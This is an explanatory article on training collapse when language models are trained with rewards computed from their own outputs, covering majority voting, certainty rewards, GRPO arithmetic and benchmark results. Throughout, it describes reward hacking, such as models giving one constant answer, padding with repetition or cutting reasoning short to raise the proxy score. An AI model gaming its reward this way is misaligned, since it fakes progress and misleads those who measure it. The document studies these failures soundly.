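# Training collapse in self-rewarding reinforcement learning: causes, warning signs and remedies

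## How a model is trained on its own answers

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a rule turns the output into a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Given a problem, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, and repeats until the response is complete. Training changes this probability distribution, which researchers call the policy. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training, and the starting model is the model before reinforcement learning began.

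Mathematics suits this kind of training because a few lines of code can check the result. The model reasons step by step and puts its final answer in an agreed place. The code compares that answer with the known one and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This is a ground-truth reward, and training on it is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) expect the supply of known answers to run short. Human labelling is expensive, and once models match the experts in a specialised field, few people can provide reliable answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to address a more ordinary shortage, which is that new problems given to a model in use come without answers.

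One way around this is a proxy reward, a score computed from the model's own outputs that stands in for correctness. The most common kind is based on a vote. Researchers sample many rollouts for the same problem, treat the most frequent final answer as if it were correct (a pseudo-label), and reward each rollout that agrees with it. They hope this works because a model's most common answer has long been observed to be right more often than a single answer drawn at random. Certainty rewards, the other main family, instead reward the model for confident token predictions.

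### From voting to training

Researchers used majority voting to pick a model's answers before they used it for training. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and reports the most common answer without changing the model. That same year, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate its own majority-voted solutions. In 2024 Archiki Prasad and colleagues used self-consistency to train a model on preferences between its own answers. Such work typically trained the model for only one or a few rounds.

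Two projects in 2025 put the vote inside a reinforcement learning loop, so that the model votes again at every step. Zuo and colleagues called their method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the model trains on the unlabelled test problems before answering them. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of thirty problems from a hard American high-school competition. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) developed nearly the same method at the same time in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and called it Self-Rewarded Training. They mostly trained on one set of problems and tested on others, and they continued training long enough to see it go wrong.

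"Self-rewarding" can also refer to the language models of Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, which act as judges and grade free-form text, such as replies to open-ended instructions. The analysis by He and colleagues excludes that kind of training. The separation makes sense because a researcher with the answer key to a set of mathematics problems can measure exactly how often the vote was wrong, but has no such key for checking the grades given to essays.

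### One training step

A step begins with a batch of problems. For each one the current model generates a group of rollouts, and a program extracts the final answers and counts them. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 rollouts for the vote and keep 32 of them for the update, which saves computation. Shafayat and colleagues use the same 32 for both. They leave rollouts without a readable answer out of the vote, and they drop a problem altogether if no rollout has one. Each rollout $i$, with final answer $a_i$, then receives the majority-vote reward:

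$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common answer in the group} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The next stage turns rewards into advantages, which set the direction and strength of the push on each rollout. Most of this research uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each rollout against the others for the same problem:

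$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward of the $G$ rollouts in the group, and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. A positive advantage makes a rollout more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so sound reasoning that ends in an unpopular answer becomes less probable along with the answer.

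The update itself then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the quantity below. GRPO computes it for every token $t$ of every rollout $i$, then averages over the tokens of each rollout, over the rollouts in the group and over the problems in the batch:

$$\min\big[\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big] - \beta D_{i,t}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model sampled the rollout. To keep each update small, the clip removes the incentive to move this ratio much further than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. A common setting for $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

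The last term is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as $D = u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight, which is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in the runs of Shafayat and colleagues. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the penalty on the grounds that long reasoning training moves a model far from its start anyway. That argument assumed ground-truth rewards. Under a majority-vote reward, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that ties the model to anything outside its current behaviour,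 and it ties it to the starting model, which may itself be wrong.

Then the cycle repeats with the updated model. Zuo and colleagues count this as a strength, because a better model produces better votes. But the loop also carries mistakes from one round into the next.

### A group of eight

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. The model samples eight rollouts, of which five give the answer 15 and three give 12. The majority vote makes 15 the pseudo-label, so the five wrong rollouts get a reward of 1 and the three correct ones get 0. The mean reward is 0.625, and the standard deviation is about 0.484.

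| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | Ground-truth reward | Advantage under ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 12 (right) | 3 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.29 |

(Code that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the spread gives +0.72 and −1.21.)

The vote has reversed the sign of every advantage. The update pushes each correct rollout down harder than it pushes each wrong one up, because the correct ones are the minority. The next time the model sees this problem, it will probably give the answer 15 more often, making the vote more lopsided. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows each round.

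*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority like this can arise. The model's most probable answer may be 15, in which case sampling more rollouts only makes a wrong majority more likely. Or its most probable answer may be 12, and the sample was unlucky. If a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, about 26% of groups of eight rollouts will have a wrong majority, as will about 18% of groups of 64.

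### Label accuracy and reward accuracy

If the correct answers are known, the quality of the vote can be measured in two ways. Label accuracy is the share of problems whose pseudo-label is correct. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose proxy reward equals their ground-truth reward. Both are 0 in the group above, because the label is wrong, five rollouts received 1 instead of 0, and three received 0 instead of 1.

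In a different group of eight, no rollout finds the right answer. Two agree on a wrong answer and the other six each give a different wrong one. The answer with two votes becomes the pseudo-label, so label accuracy is again 0. But the other six rollouts receive a reward of 0, as they would have with the answer key, so reward accuracy is 75%. Zuo and colleagues call this a lucky hit. In general, when the pseudo-label is wrong, reward accuracy in a group of $G$ is $1 - (m + c)/G$, where $m$ rollouts voted for the false label and $c$ had the right answer. When the wrong answers are scattered, $m$ is small and reward accuracy stays high.

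The effect is large on hard problems. When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, label accuracy was 37% and reward accuracy was 92%. The most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the base model's predictions. *TR-ICRL* (2026), whose method feeds the rewards back through the prompt without changing the model's weights, reports a label accuracy of 16.56% and a reward accuracy of 71.71% on the same test. Zuo and colleagues consider lucky hits a main reason their method works on problems that the model mostly gets wrong.

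High reward accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The model solved about 13% of AIME 2024 attempts before training, so a reward of 0 for every rollout would have been roughly 87% accurate and taught the model nothing. Where the errors fall also matters. In the lucky-hit group, the two rollouts with the false label each get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six each get −0.58. A ground-truth reward would have been 0 for all eight rollouts and produced no update. Making the six scattered wrong answers less likely frees some probability for other answers, possibly including the right one, but the only answer the update directly promotes is wrong. Yu, He and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that group-relative advantages can amplify false signals in this way, and that most of the noise came from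 answers with moderate agreement.

### Plateau, lock-in, reward hacking and collapse

Four terms for what happens next are easily confused, and two of them describe the accuracy curve. In a plateau, accuracy stops rising although training continues. In a collapse, accuracy falls steeply while the proxy reward stays high or rises.

Lock-in is the state in which nearly all rollouts for a single problem give the same answer and training no longer changes it. This stall follows from the GRPO formula. If all eight rollouts agree, each receives a reward of 1, so none differs from the mean and every advantage is zero. *DAPO* describes the same stall for ground-truth rewards, where it occurs when every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong. Under a majority vote, it occurs whenever the rollouts are unanimous, whatever their answer. Lock-in is harmless when the answer is right, but the damage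 is irreversible when it is wrong, according to *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A run tends to plateau once most problems have locked in.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without making answers more correct. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model could earn a perfect majority-vote reward by giving the same response to every problem. Their own model came close to this late in training, when it wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Unlike a model that has locked in on 15 for the problem above, a model that hacks the reward this way answers 15 to every problem, and its accuracy curve will show a collapse.

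### The tests and the DAPO problems

Most of the evidence comes from a few mathematics tests. GSM8K is the easiest. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. It has 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The MATH dataset, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 MATH test problems that OpenAI researchers held out for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).

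The AMC (American Mathematics Competitions) are multiple-choice exams with five options per question, covering algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, according to EvalScope. A common test version, Hugging Face's *AIMO Validation AMC*, contains 83 problems from the 2022 and 2023 exams, rewritten to have integer answers. The AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is harder and smaller. Awesome Papers' *AIME 2024* lists 30 problems for the year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Researchers usually average over 16 or 32 responses per problem, which reduces random variation in the score but does not broaden the test.

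Many of the longer runs train on DAPO-Math-17K, the problem set released with *DAPO*. Shafayat and colleagues count 17,398 problems in it. Most come from a competition-training website, and every answer is an integer. Where the original answer was an expression such as $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, a language model rewrote the question to ask for $a+b+c$. The purpose was to make answers easy to check, but integer answers help voting just as much, because two rollouts that write the same fraction differently could otherwise count as disagreeing. The set includes correct answers, but self-rewarded runs use them only to measure how often the vote was right.

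## Choosing a reward and knowing how it can be exploited

A model can score well on any proxy reward without being right. The easiest way to do this usually follows from the reward's formula, so it is worth working out before a run starts. Most of the research is about the majority-vote reward and four certainty rewards.

### Majority vote and the constant answer

Majority voting assumes that agreement among attempts at a problem should be a sign of correctness, because attempts can go wrong in many ways but right in only one. The easiest way to exploit this is to give every problem the same answer, as Shafayat and colleagues' model nearly did.

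The habit can start with a lucky-hit group, where the update promotes a wrong answer that only two of eight rollouts gave. If that answer is 0, the update probably makes 0 a little more likely on other problems too, because the same parameters produce all the answers.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the result. The problem is to write $3+\frac{1}{3+\frac{1}{3+\frac{1}{3}}}$ as an irreducible fraction $m/n$ and give $m+n$. A model trained on majority votes correctly simplified the expression to 109/33 and wrote that 109 + 33 = 142, but in the next sentence it gave $m+n$ as 0.

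In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the same thing when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose Alibaba model, on science questions. The model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose in one response, and derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel in another. Both responses then gave 0 as the final answer and received the full reward.

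The vote counts only final answers, and the whole rollout shares one advantage, so the working towards 142 earned as much credit as the final answer of 0. Someone who skims the working will therefore think the model is healthy, but counting the final answers to unrelated problems immediately shows that it keeps answering 0.

Majority voting also needs answers that software can compare. A vote on code is hard to define because two correct programs rarely match line by line. Certainty rewards don't need an extracted answer, which is a large part of their appeal.

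### Four ways to reward confidence

Certainty rewards rest on the assumption that a model is more often right when it is confident. In the formulas below, $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution over its whole vocabulary at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token it sampled there, and $T$ is the length of the response in tokens.

Sequence probability is the simplest of the four:

$$r = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t)$$

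If the reward is the product of the token probabilities, extra tokens can lower it but never raise it, because no probability exceeds 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of ten tokens scores 0.35 and one of a hundred tokens scores about 0.00003. The easiest exploit is therefore to stop early. GRPO makes this worse. If one short rollout in a group of eight is far more probable than the rest, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the others get about −0.38 each, whether or not their answers are correct.

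Trajectory-level entropy, despite its name, is the logarithm of the sequence probability divided by the length:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t)$$

Token-level entropy uses the whole distribution at each position instead of only the token drawn:

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Both rewards are averages, so a model can easily raise them by adding tokens that score above the average or removing tokens that score below it. Repetition adds high-scoring tokens, because text that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. For example, 200 tokens of reasoning with an average entropy of 0.5 earn a reward of −0.5. Adding 800 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 raises the reward to about −0.11. Leaving out the uncertain parts of the reasoning also raises it.

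Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ the same probability:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(-\log|V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\log p_t(v)\Big)$$

Papers often call training on this reward Intuitor, after the method that introduced it. The inner sum gives every token equal weight, so the many thousands of tokens that the model would never pick dominate it. Self-certainty therefore rewards ruling tokens out more than settling on one. For example, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, self-certainty is about 28 if the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and gives each of the others $e^{-40}$. It is only about 4.6 if the model puts 99% on one token and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the rest, although this prediction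 has lower entropy and most people would call it more confident.

This makes self-certainty a less direct push towards the likeliest response, but it also removes the upper limit on the reward. Entropy cannot fall below zero, whereas self-certainty can keep growing as unlikely tokens become even less likely. Self-certainty is also averaged over the response, so predictable filler raises it. Zhang and colleagues show a model trained this way responding to a short question about a Python function by restating the same three-step plan again and again.

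Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show a subtler case in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. The model had to add up the proper divisors of 284, then add up the proper divisors of the result. Early in self-certainty training, it solved the problem in 2,691 tokens. By the end, it took 3,641 tokens, repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors of 284, and left out one it had already computed. Its answer was wrong, although its mean self-certainty had risen from 93.74 to 101.60.

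Lock-in limits further training under majority voting, but not under certainty rewards. Even when all eight rollouts give the same answer, their certainty scores differ slightly. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so small differences produce updates about as large as big differences do, and training continues to favour the most certain rollout even though all eight answers are identical.

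Lu and colleagues construct a small mathematical example in which training a model on its own certainty first helps and then hurts. The model chooses among three opening tokens, with initial probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%. Only the second token leads to a correct response, but certainty increases from the first token to the third. Training first moves probability from the first token to the second, which raises the chance of a correct response to about 51.5%. It then moves probability to the third token, and the chance of a correct response falls to zero while certainty continues to rise.

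### Five rewards on one model

He and colleagues compared all five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model without instruction tuning. Each run made one pass through DAPO-Math-17K, or about 270 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. They tuned the settings separately for each reward, so a poor result is unlikely to come from settings that suited a different reward.

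He and colleagues saw three failure patterns. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded gradually, did not collapse within the pass, and kept label accuracy higher than the other rewards did. (For a certainty reward, they define label accuracy as the share of problems on which the most confident response is correct.) Sequence probability led to length collapse, in which the model became confident and its responses became too short. Both entropy rewards led to repetition collapse, in which the model padded its responses with repeated text. This lowered the entropy without improving the answers.

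These patterns are close to what the formulas predict. He et al. suggest that normalising sequence probability by length, for instance by using the average log-probability, would reduce the bias towards brevity. It probably would, but the average log-probability is the trajectory-level entropy reward, which failed through repetition in the same comparison, so this fix would replace excessive brevity with repetition.

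Surviving one pass also doesn't guarantee that a run will remain stable. When a majority-vote run was extended under the most stable settings found in the experiments, it collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

### Certainty rewards on code

An averaged reward can also rise because the model cuts text, as happened on programming problems. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, on 6,753 programming problems. They tested self-certainty, the two entropy rewards, and probability disparity, which is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. For comparison, they trained the same model with a ground-truth reward from running test cases.

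| | Step 10 or start | Step 100, certainty rewards | Step 100, test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy (lower = more confident) | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

All four rewards divide by length, so none of them directly favors short responses. The more likely reason the responses became shorter is that the long reasoning contained most of the uncertain tokens, and dropping it raised the average. The responses also began close to the limit of 8,192 tokens, which left little room for padding. The shorter responses were still more repetitive than before, and words that mark reasoning became less than half as frequent.

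The early scores showed no sign of this. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, the model trained with token-level entropy as its reward scored 16.6% at step 30, above the 15.4% that training with test cases reached by step 100. Scores under all four certainty rewards then levelled off or declined, with the largest fall under self-certainty, to 9.3% by step 200. Training with probability disparity also hurt mathematics performance. The share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105. Jin and colleagues recommend putting effort into obtaining checkable rewards, or else using certainty rewards only early in training.

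### Does self-certainty collapse?

Self-certainty was one of the two slowest rewards to degrade in the work of He and colleagues, but other teams saw it fail badly. Rahman and colleagues report that it collapsed in every setting they tried. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, this took about 200 steps. In the main run of Lu and colleagues, accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.43% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while mean self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54.

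| | He | Rahman | Lu | Jin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| Training problems | about 17,000, mathematics | 1,024, mathematics | 7,420, mathematics | 6,753, programming |
| Steps | about 270 | 496 | 115 | 200 |
| Learning rate | 1e-6 | 1e-6 | 3e-6 at peak | 1e-6 |
| KL weight | none | 0.001 | 0.005 | none |
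| Response limit (tokens) | 7,168 | 2,048 | 3,072 | 8,192 |
| Outcome | no collapse | collapse after about 200 steps | zero accuracy by step 80 | steepest decline of four rewards |

No single row of the table explains why the model trained by He and colleagues did not collapse when the others did. Their run lasted longer than the other models took to fail, so it was not simply too short. Lu and colleagues used a higher learning rate, but only at its peak. Allowing for warm-up and decay, their model reached zero after the equivalent of very roughly 160 steps at the lower rate, and the models of Rahman and of Jin failed at that lower rate too. A missing KL penalty cannot be the cause, since the run without collapse had none.

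Repeated exposure to the same problems might matter. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had trained on its 1,024 problems about twelve times by step 200, whereas He's model trained on each problem once. But Lu's model failed before finishing its first pass through the data. The starting model cannot fully explain collapse either. Zhang and colleagues' runs include Qwen3-1.7B-Base at a learning rate of 3e-6, and they report that self-certainty collapsed on both of the training sets they plot.

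The limit on response length probably accounts for part of the drop in scores. A model that pads its reasoning will hit a short limit before it states an answer and score nothing, even if its reasoning was sound. The 3,641-token response about the divisors of 284 would have exceeded the 3,072 tokens that Lu and colleagues allowed in training (they raised the limit for that example). But Jin and colleagues allowed the most tokens and still saw a steep decline.

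The remaining explanation is some combination of model, data and settings, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. The result from He and colleagues is also weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, because in their tuning experiments self-certainty stayed stable across batch sizes and numbers of rollouts but barely improved accuracy. A model that has hardly responded to a reward has had little chance to exploit it. When a self-certainty run is flat and stable, the first thing to check is whether the model is learning anything.

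The severity varies even within one paper. In a separate comparison by Lu and colleagues, plain self-certainty training lost only seven points, from 69.7% to 62.7%.

### Selective internal feedback

Lu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the averaging. They sorted the tokens of each response into bands by self-certainty and trained separate models, each using the mean self-certainty of one band as the reward. Rewarding only the most certain tenth of tokens gave fast gains and then a large decline, while rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain and ended at about 60% accuracy.

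Their repair, selective internal feedback, requires a response to be more certain across most of this ranking:

1. Sort the tokens of each response from most to least certain, and average them in ten windows of 100 tokens spread evenly from the top of the ranking to the bottom.
2. Compare responses to the same problem in pairs. One beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
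3. Give a reward of 1 to a response that beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
4. Leave responses shorter than 550 tokens out of the comparison and the update, and skip any problem on which all the rewards are equal.

A block of repeated text can score well in a few windows but not in eight, and with the minimum length, training never reinforces a very short response. In the comparison where plain self-certainty ended at 62.7%, the repaired version peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%. Across twelve mathematics and science tests, the repaired version's final Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model averaged 39.19%, against 34.48% for the best checkpoint of plain self-certainty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 45.29% and 43.46%. Majority voting did better than the repaired version on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 27.07% against 26.17%.

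Training on the correct answers averaged 36.09% and 43.81% on the two Qwen models, and the repaired reward also beat it on both. A reward without access to the answers should not normally do better than training on them, so some of the gain may come from changes in format or length.

Simpler changes did not prevent collapse. Randomly discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of responses led to final accuracies of 0%, 3.12% and 15.14%, respectively. When the two most certain responses out of eight received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0, accuracy peaked at 75.89% at step 20 and ended at 6.14%.

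Together, the windows and the minimum length probably do much to prevent collapse, although the experiment that removed them was too short to show it. Average accuracy on five tests fell only from 47.24% to 46.75%, but the comparison lasted just 40 steps. Without the windows and the minimum length, a response has to beat three quarters of the others on mean self-certainty, which with eight responses means finishing in the top two. Training collapsed under this same rule in the longer run.

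The repair has been tested only briefly, in one run of 115 steps on MATH per model and in 80 steps of test-time training. Both are well short of the 1,000 steps at which majority voting collapsed under He and colleagues' most stable settings.

### Exploits and their symptoms

| Reward | Cheapest exploit | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One constant final answer | Unrelated problems get the same answer, sometimes after correct working |
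| Self-certainty | Predictable filler, or leaving out uncertain reasoning | Restated plans and repeated checks; on code, much shorter responses |
| Token-level entropy | Repetition, or leaving out uncertain reasoning | Loops that run to the token limit; on code, much shorter responses |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Repetition of high-probability tokens, or leaving out uncertain reasoning | Repeated phrases as entropy falls; on code, much shorter responses |
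| Sequence probability | Stopping early | Very short, confident responses with little reasoning |

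## Reading the curves on GSM8K, AMC and other tests

A model usually takes a few hundred steps to settle into one of these exploits, and its accuracy tends to rise in the meantime. Three experiments ran long enough to show accuracy then falling, but their step counts are hard to compare directly because their models and settings differ.

### Three experiments

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over the DAPO problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, averaging 32 responses per problem. They used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) instead of GRPO. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts for the same problem and does not divide by the spread of the rewards. Average accuracy roughly doubled, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then fell steeply. The peak was about 75% of the accuracy that training on the correct answers eventually reached.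 The fall coincided with a sudden jump in both the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model. By step 1,200, the model was giving 1 as its answer to every problem.

One pass through the DAPO problems takes about 1,090 steps at 16 problems per step. The decline began before the model had seen any problem twice, so repeated problems cannot have caused it.

The same model trained for longer without collapsing on other data. On 12,000 MATH problems, voting at first matched ground-truth training, and accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. On 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, the model did not collapse in ten passes. But those ten passes take only about 570 steps, roughly where the DAPO run peaked, so this is weak evidence that the AIME problems are safer. When Shafayat and colleagues repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, the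 model again collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH. Its results on the old AIME problems were mixed.

He and colleagues' main majority-vote run trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with GRPO on the DAPO problems. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 40 AMC problems from 2023. Early in training, voting matched or beat ground-truth training on all three tests. After that, the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell. The extended run that collapsed at around step 1,000 used the same model and problems.

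Zhang and colleagues trained six models with majority voting, self-certainty and entropy rewards as baselines for their own remedy. Their training sets were MATH (7,500 problems), the English part of DAPO (14,109) and Open-RS (7,000). They tracked accuracy on 5,000 held-out MATH problems. Self-certainty and entropy training collapsed with every model they plotted, and majority voting collapsed with several. Scores on GSM8K and AMC also rose quickly and then collapsed.

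| | Shafayat | He | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Six models, 1.7B to 8B |
| Problems per step × rollouts | 16 × 32 | 64 × 8 | 128 × 8 |
| Learning rate | 1e-6 | 1e-6 | 3e-6 |
| Steps per pass through DAPO | about 1,090 | about 270 | about 110 |
| Length of DAPO run (steps) | at least 1,200 | about 270, extended to about 1,000 | 300–330 |
| Turning point under voting | peak at 400–600 | collapse around 1,000 in the extended run | collapse within the run for some models |

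A step means something different in each column. Shafayat's model had trained on 6,400 to 9,600 problems, each once, when it peaked. The extended run in He's paper had gone through about 64,000, counting repeats, by the time it collapsed. Both runs generated 512 rollouts per step, so they are much closer when measured in rollouts. A claim that a method "stayed stable for 300 steps" is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size, the number of rollouts and the learning rate.

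Outside mathematics, the science model of Rahman and colleagues was answering 0 at step 846.

### Scores before and after collapse

Zhang and colleagues give the fullest set of numbers. These are their scores, in percent, for models trained on the DAPO problems:

| Starting model | Test | Before training | Ground truth | Majority vote | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GSM8K | 27.82 | 87.19 | 91.66 | 77.63 | 80.82 |
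| Qwen3-8B-Base | AMC | 20.93 | 61.75 | 50.00 | 49.85 | 45.48 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GSM8K | 26.15 | 85.14 | 64.06 | 44.81 | 82.79 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AMC | 21.08 | 52.86 | 40.81 | 35.39 | 43.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 65.73 | 78.17 | 70.96 | 74.71 | 65.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AMC | 10.54 | 25.90 | 17.62 | 17.32 | 17.32 |

It would be easy to read this table as saying that self-rewarded training always helps, if sometimes only a little. But at least for Qwen3-4B-Base, the self-rewarded scores come from checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that predate the collapse. Zhang and colleagues also tested that model afterwards, including on CRUX, a test of reasoning about what short programs do:

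| Reward | GSM8K, before → after | AMC, before → after | CRUX, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64.06 → 4.85 | 40.81 → 1.36 | 53.00 → 52.75 |
| Self-certainty | 44.81 → 3.34 | 35.39 → 2.71 | 50.12 → 8.12 |
| Entropy | 82.79 → 2.35 | 43.37 → 3.46 | 50.75 → 31.75 |

Under all three rewards, the model ended up far worse at mathematics than before training. Voting did narrower damage, hardly changing the score on CRUX, a code test that does not use the boxed final answer counted in the vote. Zhang and colleagues suggest that voting had mostly corrupted the boxed answer, whereas the repetition learned from certainty rewards carried over to code.

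A mathematics score near zero after majority-vote training does not necessarily mean that the model has forgotten how to do mathematics. But collapse can also affect the model's working, which had become incoherent by step 1,200 in Shafayat's model.

### Why GSM8K and AMC differ

Zhang and colleagues compare voting to ground-truth training for eleven combinations of starting model and problem set. On GSM8K, voting scored higher in five, lower in five and the same in one. On AMC, it scored lower in ten and higher in one, by 0.15 points.

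Much of the difference probably comes from answer format. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.4% on MATH-500 but only 27.82% on GSM8K, although MATH-500 contains competition problems and GSM8K contains grade-school ones. The model probably often reached the right answer on GSM8K but did not present it in a form the grading program could read, or did not stop after giving it. Voting on the DAPO problems then added 63.8 points on GSM8K and only 6.2 on MATH-500.

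Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gives a rough idea of the gain without this obstacle, because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. It started higher on GSM8K (65.73%) than on MATH-500 (39.2%), as one would expect. Voting added 5.2 points on GSM8K when the training problems came from DAPO and 13.0 when they came from MATH. If Qwen3-8B-Base gained a similar amount from better reasoning, around 50 points of its 64-point gain came from format and other answering habits. This estimate is crude because the two models differ in much more than instruction tuning.

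Gains of this size are possible without any mathematics in the training data. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the researchers trained a version of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on strings of random tokens and decided the rewards by coin toss. The only meaningful part of the input was an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. After 500 steps, accuracy on held-out problems had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A model can evidently gain up to 48 points just by getting used to answering as the prompt asks.

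Anyone starting from a base model can easily check for this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt or by grading the starting model's responses with a more lenient program. The resulting score is a fairer baseline than 27.82%.

If format accounts for most of the GSM8K gain, it is less surprising that training on majority-vote answers can match or beat training on correct ones there. The model can already do the arithmetic, and almost any reward that favours readable answers will bring out that ability. AMC problems require more than this. Correct labels on hard training problems can reinforce a solution that the model finds only occasionally, whereas voting will usually mark it wrong.

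This doesn't explain why Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with voting, reached only 64.06% on GSM8K after training on DAPO but 90.07% after training on MATH. Collapse is the likely reason. Zhang and colleagues point out that collapse leaves the baselines only a small part of the data to learn from, and the DAPO run may have failed before the model had fully learned the format.

The AMC scores are also noisier because the test has only 83 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of up to about 5.5 points. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, and a score near 90% has a standard error of under one point. The gaps to ground truth of about 12 points after DAPO training are therefore hard to dismiss, but a gap of two or three points on AMC means little by itself. The stronger evidence is that ten of the eleven comparisons go in the same direction.

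### Random rewards

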